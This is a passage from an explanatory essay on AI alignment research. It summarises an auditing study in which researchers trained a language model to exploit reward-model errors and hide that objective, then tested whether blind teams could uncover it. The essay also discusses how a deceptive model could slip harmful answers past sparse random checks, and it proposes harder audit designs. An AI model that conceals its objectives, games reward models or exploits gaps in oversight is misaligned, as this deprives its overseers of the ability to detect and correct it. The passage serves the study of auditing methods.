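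Marks and colleagues expect training to favour characters over new goal-directed circuitry because the network can already simulate characters, and reusing that ability is the easy way to earn reward. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning can build goal-directed behaviour without any characters, as it did in networks that learned chess and Go without human games. Much longer training, or tasks unlike anything a person does, could therefore make their account less accurate. They had not noticed this happening during 2025, when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but they present that only as an impression.

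### Auditing a model with a planted objective

If a model's goals can't be determined from its outputs, investigators need another way to find them. Hubinger and colleagues distrust occasional checks on a model's answers, partly because a deceptive model could give a harmful answer on the chance that it won't be checked. If developers check 1% of answers at random, a single harmful answer has a 99% chance of going unchecked.

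Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested a more thorough approach in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model the objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when its users would not want that. They first trained it on invented documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors and not to reveal its objective.

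The model also exploited errors that it had only read about and had never received a reward for exploiting. One aim accounts for both the trained and the untrained behaviour, so the model learned more than a set of separate habits. This is weaker evidence that the model searches internally or has a lasting goal, because it could have produced the same behaviour by recalling the documents and acting as the kind of assistant they describe.

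Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, using prompts that drew out information the model tended to withhold, and using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features much as transcoders do. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it didn't identify the objective. With so few teams, skill or luck could partly explain the difference. The successful teams also had the training data, so the study doesn't isolate the value of looking inside the network.

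The researchers planted the objective, which limits what we can learn from the audit about goals that arise on their own. The training data contained documents that stated the objective, so a team could find it by searching for the right words. A goal that emerged from ordinary preference training would leave no such documents. The planted objective was also visible in everyday replies, whereas a deceptively aligned model would match the posterior on the prompts that auditors are likely to try.

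The persona account gives some reason to think audits could still work. If harmful motives come from characters in the training text, a network should represent them with familiar concepts such as resentment or ambition, and investigators can build probes for those in advance. These probes could miss the router that switches from Alice to Bob, or a goal that belongs to no character. In a harder test, researchers would plant an objective without describing it in the training data, train the model until its replies matched an ordinary model's on all the auditors' prompts, and then see whether anyone could find the objective from the weights.
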